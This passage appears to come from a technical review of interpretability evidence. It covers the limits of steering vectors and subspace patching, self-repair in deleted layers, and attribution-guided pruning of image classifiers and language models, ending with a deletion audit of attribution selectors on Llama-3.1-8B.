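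Suppose a model has a two-dimensional activation and outputs its first coordinate. Adding $\alpha(1,0)$ or $\alpha(1,5)$ to the activation raises the output by $\alpha$, even though the two vectors point in very different directions (their cosine is $1/\sqrt{26}\approx 0.20$). Steering with $(1,5)$ therefore works, but reading it as an attribution would rank the second coordinate five times as high as the first, when the second has no effect on the output. The ambiguity affects conclusions drawn from outputs alone, and a researcher who can inspect the model's derivatives can resolve it, because the gradient of the output is $(1,0)$.

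The result holds only to first order. If the output were $h_1+0.1\,h_2^2$, the gradient at the origin would still be $(1,0)$, but steering along $(1,5)$ would change the output by $\alpha+2.5\alpha^2$, compared with $\alpha$ for steering along $(1,0)$. These changes differ by only 2.5 per cent at $\alpha=0.01$, but at $\alpha=1$ they are 3.5 and 1.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that the Jacobian has a rank of at least one, so that steering can have an effect. These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable $v_0$ exists. The Jacobian's rank must also be lower than the activation's dimension, and the same $v_0$ must work on every prompt even though $J(x)$ varies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual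 stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no subspace to which all the later components are insensitive. Exact equivalence may therefore be rare in real models. Approximate equivalence is more plausible, since many directions may have very little effect.

The experiments concern the approximate version. Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B by averaging activation differences over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector $v$ and had classifiers score the trait in the generated text. Scores with and without the added vectors differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

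But the Jacobian need not map a random orthogonal vector to zero, and Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements suggest that it did not do so here. On Llama's formality task, steering with $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved them by another 64. They point out that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further, by 137, but that comparison is uneven because the replacement also removes the effect of $v$. Two unrelated shifts of 119 and 64 would combine to $\sqrt{119^2+64^2}\approx 135$, so the orthogonal vectors seem to affect the logits about as much as any random vector does. The experiment shows that very different vectors can get the same result from a trait classifier. This is nearly as damaging for the evidential question, because people usually use such classifiers to judge whether steering has worked.

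Their estimate that 94 per cent of Llama's activation space is inert is even weaker. It is based on how activations vary over 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions. Even if activations never vary along a direction, pushing them along it may have a large effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared $v$ with a vector found by a different method, the direction in which activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. These figures don't compare either vector with the unsteered model, so the small differences could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar result for Llama 2-7B-Chat. Seven styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different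 directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors performed about equally well overall across 36 datasets.

### From a means of control to a variable in the model

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, sort such claims by the evidence they need. They use a ladder of three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Refusal provides an example for each:

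- *Association.* A classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable there, but the model may not use the information.
- *Intervention.* Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the change has an effect on the prompts tested.
- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, a specific change to the activations would have made it refuse.

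Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Steering is an intervention, and it shows that the distribution of outputs varies with $\alpha$ when we add $\alpha v$. Joshi and colleagues call this a control handle. People usually conclude that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable", meaning that the model itself computes something corresponding to $v$ and uses it to produce its answer. But $v$ may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that the model does not normally take. To support that conclusion, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the vector transfers to new kinds of prompt, that its effect is confined to a narrow subspace, and ideally that it combines with other interventions as a variable in a causal model would.

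They also labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. This finding is about wording, because they placed each claim on the ladder by its verb, and someone who writes that a layer "encodes" a fact may not be making a causal claim.

Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung because it concerns what one particular output would have been without a component. In medicine nobody can observe this, because no patient both takes and does not take a drug. With a network, researchers can run the same prompt again with the component deleted. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how language models respond to deletions, point out that researchers know a network's whole causal structure and can intervene on it as often as they like. It is still hard to decide what to hold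 fixed during an intervention, and whether a direction found by an algorithm deserves the name of a human concept.

### Pathways that only the intervention opens

Makelov and colleagues show how an intervention can succeed by using a route that is inactive in ordinary operation. They study subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a unit vector $v$:

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

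Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on two prompts. Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which fits the intervention by adjusting the direction until the patch produces the output they want.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The input reaches the output only through $h_3$, because $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$, which would have one, is always zero. If we run the network on $x=1$, we can patch it by replacing the hidden state's component along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with the component from a run on $x=5$. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch spreads the difference over both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden state becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\cdot 2+1=5$, as if the input had been 5. The direction contributes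 nothing to the output in an ordinary run, even though the patch makes it look as though it carries the input there.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, on the Mary-and-John task, where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to attention heads and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues patched in activations from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, aiming to make the model answer "John". They measured the percentage of the right name's logit lead that the patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

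| What the patch replaces | Lead removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Fitted direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

For the MLP, the ignored part is whatever the block's output matrix maps to zero. This matrix reduces 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so it ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions. For the residual stream, it is the part that three heads known to matter for the task do not respond to. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model, but patching one fitted direction inside it removes nearly half the lead. Most of that effect disappears when the ignored part of the direction is removed. The residual stream direction keeps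 nearly all of its effect when its ignored part is removed. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of those heads' attention, which Makelov and colleagues computed without fitting to the output. They therefore accept this direction as faithful.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than before. So a patch in this block can succeed whatever the block has learned. They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, because the block's activations will usually differ between the two prompts and its output matrix can usually write in the direction that the later component reads.

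Weight edits can work the same way. ROME changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row, to an MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues found one-dimensional activation interventions that closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the ignored part, the interventions almost entirely stopped working. Using a dormant pathway is acceptable for an edit, since its purpose is to change the model, but the edit's success does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

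### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions are real facts about how networks distribute information, and that activations will normally vary in ways that later components ignore. They also object that the test would reject the one direction in the toy network that everybody considers genuine, $h_3$, which is plainly the route from input to output. When they remove the ignored part of that direction and patch from $x=5$ into $x=1$, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 per cent of the effect.

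This objection depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to unit length. Removing the ignored part of $(0,0,1)$ leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, which is shorter than a unit vector, and the patching formula requires a unit vector. Rescaled to length 1, the remaining direction gives a hidden state of $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and an output of $2\cdot 1.6+1.8=5$, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. It also removes the loss for the suspect direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and patching that direction always overwrites the whole output. The toy network therefore shows how a dormant pathway works, but not whether the test can detect one.

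The reply is stronger on GPT-2. The fitted MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, on a task the model gets right about 92 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a logit-based measure can change a lot without any answer changing. Makelov and colleagues consider the logits more informative, because several components usually share a signal, and three with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. The MLP patch is still a rather weak example of misleading control, because an engineer who needed the answer to change would not have called it a success.

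The experiments on facts do not have that weakness, because the fitted directions did change the model's answer, for instance from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues reply that Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it had only learned to return one answer. They suspect that many directions could do this and do not regard any of them as a meaningful explanation. Both sides therefore agree that when an optimiser searches at a chosen place for a change that produces one particular answer, finding one is poor evidence that the answer came from that place. Wang and Veitch's fitted edits on randomly chosen heads are a related case.

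### Backup components and self-repair

Redundancy can make a test fail even when the attribution is right. McGrath and colleagues deleted attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For every layer, they compared the direct logit attribution for the model's top-ranked token with the total effect of deleting the layer, which includes the resulting changes in later layers. In most layers, deletion did less damage than the attribution suggested, although one would expect it to do at least as much.

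Later layers were compensating. When attention layer 18 was deleted, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit also lowered it less when the layers promoting that token were deleted. Both effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

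McGrath and colleagues give a minimal model of self-repair. In normal operation, a component's value $x$ equals the input $u$. The output is $y=x+b$, where the backup $b$ is zero when $x=u$ and equals $u$ when $x$ takes any other value.

With $u=3$, the intact system gets its whole output of 3 from $x$. If we set $x$ to zero, the backup supplies 3 and the output stays the same. Direct logit attribution would give $x$ a score of 3, and a deletion test would give it zero. Both scores are correct, because direct logit attribution measures what $x$ contributes to the output in the intact model, while the deletion test measures how much the output changes when $x$ is removed.

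Partial compensation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one component contributes 10 logits and later layers restore 70 per cent of them, while another contributes 4 and has no backup. Deleting the first lowers the output by 3 logits, and deleting the second lowers it by 4. These losses are the right figures to use for pruning, because they describe the pruned model, but someone who used them to check an attribution would wrongly conclude that the smaller contributor matters more. The last row of the table at the start of this section represents this kind of check. Right attributions fail it half the time, so after a failure the probability that the attribution is right is still 0.19, compared with 0.02 in the row before. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes more generally that methods based on counterfactual interventions systematically miss real causes when there are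 redundant ones.

Layers also partly cancel each other's contributions in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families it was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, so each layer partly reversed the one before. The correction grows with the size of the preceding layer's contribution. Later layers may partly cancel a steering vector in the same way, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often takes extreme strengths. If they are right, an engineer could have the correct direction and still see no effect at moderate strength. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it is not a necessary feature of transformers.

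### A control that goes through the same fitting procedure

One can find out how often wrong attributions succeed by deliberately constructing some. Eftekharizadeh does this for a claim about self-explanation in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026). Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether a model still uses the cue when it explains its answer afterwards.

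In the most promising case, a fitted direction recovered the identity of the cue almost perfectly ($R^2=0.95$). In all three repetitions, intervening on this direction shifted the explanation's next-token probabilities more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. Eftekharizadeh also used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled cue labels, so that it could contain no information about which cue the model had seen. The scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure and the site, and only the remainder could count as evidence about the cue.

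These percentages are shares of an effect, not pass rates, so they cannot be used directly in Bayes' rule, but they do show that the choice of control can determine the conclusion. Comparison with the random direction made the success look like strong evidence because the random direction had not gone through the fitting. A fourth model passed the stricter comparison on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh reports that the intervention had changed the activations more in one condition than in the other, which could also explain the pass. A failed control does not show that the model ignores the cue, which could act through an untested pathway.

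### The case for treating control as evidence

One tradition in philosophy explains causation in terms of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes theories that regard causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". According to interventionism, the version associated with James Woodward, one thing causes another if some suitable intervention on the first would change the second. A suitable intervention affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Woodward (2015) defends the account as a contribution to method, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is, so it is a natural guide for experimenters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies it to neural networks, where researchers alter the parts of a proposed mechanism one at a time to learn what each contributes.

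On the interventionist view, successful steering already shows causation, so it is odd to call it mere control. If adding $v$ at layer 16 reliably makes a model more formal, the activation at layer 16 is a cause of formality. Correlation could not have shown this, and an engineer who only wants more formal text needs nothing else. Interventionism also gives a good reason to prefer patching and deletion to any score that nobody has tested by changing the model.

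The interventionist account does not support inferring that a component normally produces the output just because changing it changes the output. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, $h_2$ is a cause by the interventionist standard, because setting it to 2 raises the output by 4. But $h_2$ is zero in every ordinary run, so it explains nothing about those runs. The patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, so its success does not show which of them affected the output. Interventionists can draw these distinctions and would ask for more interventions to settle them, such as patching $h_1$ alone. They therefore have no reason to resist the objection, which is to stopping after one successful intervention.

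The philosopher Ian Hacking makes a different argument, about what exists. Nobody can see an electron, but physicists spray electrons onto a metal sphere to change its charge. Hacking thinks that such use is better evidence that electrons are real than any theory's success in explaining things. He calls such entities "instruments not for thinking but for doing" (Hacking, 1997, *Experimentation and scientific realism*). By analogy, a direction that lets us change a model's honesty at will must be something real in the model.

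The analogy with electrons supports less than it seems to. Hacking asks us to believe in the electron without believing every theory about it. Similarly, we could accept that a steering vector has real effects without accepting that "honesty" is the right name for it, but the name is usually what people want to confirm. The case for electrons also rests on their regular use in many different experiments, including ones that investigate other things. A vector that has shifted one trait on one set of prompts has no such record. It would begin to acquire one if it kept working in unfamiliar settings, and if researchers could combine it with other interventions and predict the result.

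## Pruning experiments: attribution scores as a guide to what can be removed

Pruning is nearly the same operation as a deletion test of faithfulness, except that it removes the model's own components, starting with the lowest-ranked. *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer et al., 2024) points out that measuring a pruned network's accuracy resembles testing the faithfulness of its components' attribution scores. The more faithful the scores, the less damage the pruning should do. If faithfulness means predicting what happens when components are removed, successful pruning is more direct evidence for it than successful steering or editing.

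Pruning resembles a deletion test, but it has to preserve accuracy over a whole dataset, while a deletion test usually concerns one prediction. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so a pruned model's logits can shift a good deal without affecting its accuracy. Pruning also removes thousands of components together, whereas most attribution scores estimate the effect of deleting one.

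### The Taylor criterion and large deletions

Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Deleting component $i$ sets its activation $a_i$ to zero, and a Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss:

$$\mathcal L(a_i{=}0)-\mathcal L(a_i)=-a_i\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_i}+\tfrac12\,a_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial a_i^2}-\dots$$

The Taylor criterion keeps the first term and ignores its sign:

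$$T_i=\left|a_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

This is the size of gradient times activation, with the loss as the output $F$. The same formula works for a weight if the weight replaces the activation.

Training pushes weights towards values at which the gradient is small, so an essential weight can have a first-order Taylor score near zero. Suppose that two weights $w$ and $v$ both equal 1, and that the loss is $(1-w)^2+v(1-v)$. The gradient is 0 with respect to $w$ and $-1$ with respect to $v$, so the Taylor scores are 0 and 1. But deleting $w$ raises the loss by 1 and deleting $v$ leaves it unchanged, so the criterion would remove the wrong weight. Adding the second-order term corrects both estimates here, because the loss is quadratic, but second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network.

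*SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) adapts integrated gradients to this problem by shrinking a neuron's weights towards zero in steps and adding up the size of the gradient along the way. In the example, this gives $\int_0^1 2(1-w)\,dw=1$ for $w$ and $\int_0^1|1-2v|\,dv=\tfrac12$ for $v$. The order is now right, but the score for $v$ is too high because rises and falls in the loss no longer cancel.

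The experiment compared several scores on ResNet-56, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Before pruning, the network's accuracy was 93.46 per cent. The table gives its accuracy after pruning, without retraining.

| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 42.35 | 19.13 | 10.00 |
| Gradient | 77.68 | 28.31 | 10.00 |
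| Magnitude × gradient | 92.36 | 90.28 | 10.00 |
| Magnitude × gradient, integrated | 93.23 | 92.80 | 85.38 |

Magnitude times gradient is closely related to the Taylor criterion. Networks pruned with it perform well until 85 per cent of the parameters are gone, then fall to the level of guessing, while those pruned with the integrated version still classify most pictures correctly. Yvinec and colleagues fix the share to remove from each layer in advance, so the differences should come from the choice of neurons within layers.

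A first-order score seems less useful for removing whole layers. Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, scored each layer of several object detectors by summing the absolute value of gradient times activation. They zeroed the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of layers without retraining and compared the result with ranking by weight magnitude. Their abstract reports better trade-offs between accuracy and speed, but in their results the attribution ranking gave lower accuracy than weight magnitude for four of the five detectors. The gaps were at most 0.007, and the intact networks scored about 0.15, so neither ranking was clearly better. Zeroing a layer is an extreme change, and a local estimate is unlikely to predict its effect well.

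### LRP as a pruning criterion

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, tested whether LRP scores could identify which parts of an image classifier to remove. They used a variant of LRP that returns only positive contributions, and started each backward pass from a value of 1 at the correct class so that every reference image counted equally. They then added up the relevance of each convolutional filter, a unit that detects one pattern across an image, and removed the filters with the least. They compared this score with weight magnitude, the gradient and the Taylor criterion.

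In one set of experiments, they took networks already trained on ImageNet, adapted them to a smaller dataset, then removed 5 per cent of the filters at a time and retrained after each step. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Intact | Weight | Taylor | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, indoor and outdoor scenes | 55% | 88.59 | 82.07 | 83.00 | 82.72 | 83.99 |
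| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.26 | 71.84 | 72.11 | 70.53 | 74.59 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.04 | 93.36 | 93.29 | 93.05 | 93.42 |
| ResNet-50, indoor and outdoor scenes | 55% | 88.28 | 80.17 | 80.26 | 78.71 | 85.38 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.42 | 97.02 | 96.33 | 93.13 | 98.03 |

LRP led in every row, but on VGG-16 it beat the next-best score by between 0.06 and about 2.5 percentage points across five datasets.

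The gaps were much larger without retraining. Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, computed the scores from ten images per class, and repeated this 20 times. LRP's largest lead over weight magnitude at any pruning rate was 27.1 points on VGG-16, 48.3 on ResNet-18 and 30.2 on ResNet-50. Weight magnitude is at a disadvantage in this task because it contains no information about which three classes the user wants to keep. The Taylor criterion does use that information, but LRP's largest leads over it were still 9.6, 61.8 and 51.8 points respectively.

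An experiment in the same paper suggests that the neurons left after pruning are not necessarily the ones the network relies on most. Yeom and colleagues trained small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons to separate points on a plane, then deleted 1,000 neurons. Pruning by LRP and pruning by weight magnitude both preserved the boundary between the classes well, but they removed very different neurons. The 250 neurons ranked least important by LRP and the 250 ranked least important by weight magnitude overlapped by only 0.2, 3.3 and 9.8 per cent on the three datasets. Two random lists of this length would share about 8.3 per cent. With so many spare neurons, many different sets can be deleted safely, so finding one of them is weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is right.

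### The best settings for pruning and for explanation

LRP is a family of rules, and a user can choose a different one for each part of a network. Hatefi and colleagues searched for the best combination for pruning. They divided each network into four groups of layers and allowed a separate rule for each group. They also varied how attention is treated and whether components are ranked by signed or absolute relevance. The search maximised the average accuracy over 20 pruning rates, from 0 to 95 per cent.

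Most of their comparisons use only three ImageNet classes. On all 1,000 classes, the convolutional networks could lose only a couple of per cent of their parameters before accuracy suffered. The results below therefore mainly concern specialising a network to a narrow task. The "faithful" column uses rules that earlier researchers recommended for producing faithful heatmaps of the input. The last two rows are for ViT-B-16, an image transformer.

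| Components pruned | Tuned LRP | "Faithful" LRP | Yeom and colleagues' LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18 filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT neurons | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

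The comparison favours the tuned rules, since Hatefi and colleagues chose them to maximise the measure in the table. Still, the rules recommended for explanation came close to the tuned ones on the convolutional networks, though not on the transformer, where they scored 0.75 for neurons, below the 0.83 of the basic LRP rule applied everywhere. For attention heads, neither integrated gradients nor Yeom and colleagues' version of LRP did better than random choice.

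Hatefi and colleagues also tested how well the transformer rules that were best for pruning worked as explanations. They drew heatmaps with these rules and perturbed the pixels of about 1,000 images in order of relevance. The heatmaps were noisier than those from the recommended rules and did worse on this test of faithfulness, so the settings that are best for pruning need not be the best for explanation. Because one test measures the effect of removing components and the other the effect of changing pixels, these results don't show that pruning works better with unfaithful scores. They do suggest that a published ranking of attribution methods by their heatmaps is a poor guide to choosing one for pruning.

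The basic LRP rule was the best choice for nearly every layer of the convolutional networks, even though it is known for noisy heatmaps. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers have less gradient noise than the input, and that summing relevance over a whole filter reduces the noise further. In ReLU networks, basic LRP is nearly the same as gradient times activation, so its scores are close to Taylor scores computed on the class output. This is surprising, because the Taylor criterion did so badly in the earlier experiments. One possible reason is that those experiments used the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero on images the network already classifies with confidence, so these images contribute very little to the score.

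Absolute relevance also worked better than signed relevance, much as dropping the sign helped in ROAR. Filters with relevance near zero are the safest to remove.

### Shuffling the deleted weights within each layer

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested whether methods that prune an image classifier before training choose the right individual weights to remove, or only the right share to remove from each layer. One of these methods, SNIP, scores each weight by $|w\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial w|$, which is the Taylor criterion applied to an untrained network.

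SNIP's scores help decide how many weights to remove from each layer, but not which ones. After SNIP had removed 89.3 per cent of a ResNet-18's weights, the network could still train to full accuracy, whereas random pruning could remove only 20 per cent. Frankle and colleagues then randomly shuffled the positions of the removed weights within each layer, which kept the number removed per layer the same, and trained the network again. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The same happened with magnitude pruning, GraSP and SynFlow.

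They also inverted the scores, deleting the weights that each method ranks as most important. This lowered accuracy for SNIP, but the drop is not clear evidence that its ranking of weights is meaningful. Inversion also changes the proportion of weights removed from each layer, which may be why it lowers accuracy when shuffling does not. Inversion did not change GraSP's accuracy, so its score cannot work for the reason its designers gave.

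Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, went further and destroyed the data used for scoring. They assigned random labels to the images and scrambled their pixels, computed the scores, pruned, and then trained the network on the real data. The networks did as well as those pruned with scores from real data. Su and colleagues then did without a score altogether. For a ResNet with $L$ layers, they kept a share of layer $l$ proportional to

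$$(L-l+1)^2+(L-l+1)$$

with a fixed share for the final layer, and chose the weights at random. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, a ResNet-32 that had lost 98 per cent of its weights in this way reached 60.11 per cent accuracy. SNIP reached 47.97 and GraSP 59.25.

In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) found that shuffling hardly changes the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer. Since untrained weights are random draws, training starts from statistically similar weights with or without shuffling. Before the network has learned anything, there is little for an attribution score to describe faithfully.

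After training, the choice of individual weights does matter. Frankle and colleagues report that shuffling lowers the accuracy of networks pruned by magnitude at the end of training. When they applied SNIP later in training, the pruned networks became more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling. More recently, *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search method that prunes at or near the start of training and still beats its own shuffled and inverted versions, especially when few weights remain. It kept similar proportions of weights in each layer to other methods, so the gain seems to come from the choice of individual weights. Early pruning can therefore pass these tests, although the simple scores studied in 2020 did not.

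These results do not show that LRP fails on trained networks. But Yeom and colleagues found that pruning by LRP or weight magnitude removed more filters from the upper layers, while pruning by gradient or Taylor scores removed more from the lower ones. Some of LRP's advantage could come from this difference, and comparing each selection with shuffled versions of it would show how much.

### How retraining hides a bad choice

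In the shuffling experiments, every network was fully trained after pruning, so it could adapt to the remaining connections. Retraining after ordinary pruning has a similar effect. When Yeom and colleagues compared four scores for pruning VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the retrained networks' accuracies were within 0.4 percentage points of one another, and all were higher than the intact network's. A researcher could not tell from these figures alone which scores were faithful.

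Retraining does not erase every difference between pruned networks. Su and colleagues pruned 90 per cent of the weights from a trained ResNet-32 by magnitude and continued training the surviving weights, reaching 94.14 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they used only half the data in the pruning step, accuracy was 93.01 per cent. When they kept the selected connections but shuffled the surviving weights within each layer, accuracy was 92.38 per cent, about the same as when they reset the weights to their initial values (92.61 per cent). The trained values helped, even though the network had a full training schedule to relearn them.

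If an engineer can retrain the pruned network, a score that takes little compute may be enough. It is better to compare the faithfulness of scores by measuring the network before retraining.

### Wanda and the comparison on language models

Retraining a large language model after pruning takes a lot of compute, so the initial choice of which weights to remove matters more. Magnitude pruning works badly on these models because some inputs to a layer are about 100 times as large as the typical one. A weight of 0.1 with an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, while a weight of 1 with an input of 1 contributes only 1. Magnitude pruning would still remove the first weight because it is smaller.

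Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over all tokens in a sample of text. The formula has a simple justification. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes output $i$ of the layer by $-W_{ij}X_{tj}$ on token $t$, and the overall size of that change across tokens is exactly $S_{ij}$. Wanda is thus perfectly faithful to a narrow question, how much deleting one weight changes the output of its own layer. It contains no information about what later layers do with that output.

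The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on seven language tasks after removing half the weights in the linear layers. SparseGPT needs more computation and also adjusts the remaining weights.

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.94 | 54.21 |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.30 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.08 | 60.93 | 67.28 | 67.03 |

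Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer and, within a layer, from every output row. Its lead over magnitude pruning therefore cannot come from dividing the cuts better among layers, nor from retraining, since the models were not retrained. This lead is much better evidence that the score identifies which individual weights to remove than a comparison in which the method can also choose how much to cut from each layer. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that comparing weights row by row also helped magnitude pruning in language models, though not in image classifiers.

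An attribution score for the final output could improve on Wanda if it correctly measured what later layers use. Some evidence suggests that gradients add this kind of information. *Wanda++* (2025) cites an earlier method that improved on Wanda by adding first-order gradients, and itself adds gradients computed over a region of the model. Both methods are hybrids, so their success does not show that an attribution score alone would outperform Wanda. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, have since applied LRP to pruning language models, and Eswar and colleagues compare attribution scores directly with their row version of Wanda.

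The case for attribution should be strongest when the aim is to keep one ability. Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that attribution beat random pruning especially on simpler tasks with fewer classes, since its scores depend on the chosen output. Wanda can adapt to a task only through the text used to measure the inputs, and a large input on that text may be unrelated to the answer.

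## An audit by deletion: do attributed neurons carry the behaviour?

Eswar and colleagues ran two deletion tests on language models. The first compared how well seven selectors identify parts a model can work without. The second tested whether five of the seven could find parts that affect one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. Both tests deleted parts by setting whole rows of weight matrices, and their biases, to zero. Nothing else changed, so any change in behaviour came from the deleted rows.

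Three of the selectors use attribution: LRP, integrated gradients, and a consensus ranking that averages each row's rank under those two. The other four are weight magnitude, mean activation, the row version of Wanda, and random choice. The refusal test leaves out weight magnitude and Wanda.

### Deleting from the bottom and from the top

In the first test, Eswar and colleagues delete each selector's lowest-ranked rows (least-relevant-first deletion) and, separately, its highest-ranked rows (most-relevant-first). They call the difference in perplexity the validity gap:

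$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{top deleted}}-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{bottom deleted}}$$

They chose a difference partly to address the concern behind ROAR, that unfamiliarity causes some of the damage. They argue that two deletions of equal size should cause similar amounts of this damage, so subtracting one effect from the other removes it.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B after deleting 30 per cent of its rows. Rank stability is the correlation between the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples. Accuracy is the average over eight language tasks. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an accuracy of 67.1 per cent.

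| Selector | Rank stability | Perplexity, bottom deleted | Perplexity, top deleted | Accuracy, bottom deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6 |
| Wanda, by row | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3 |
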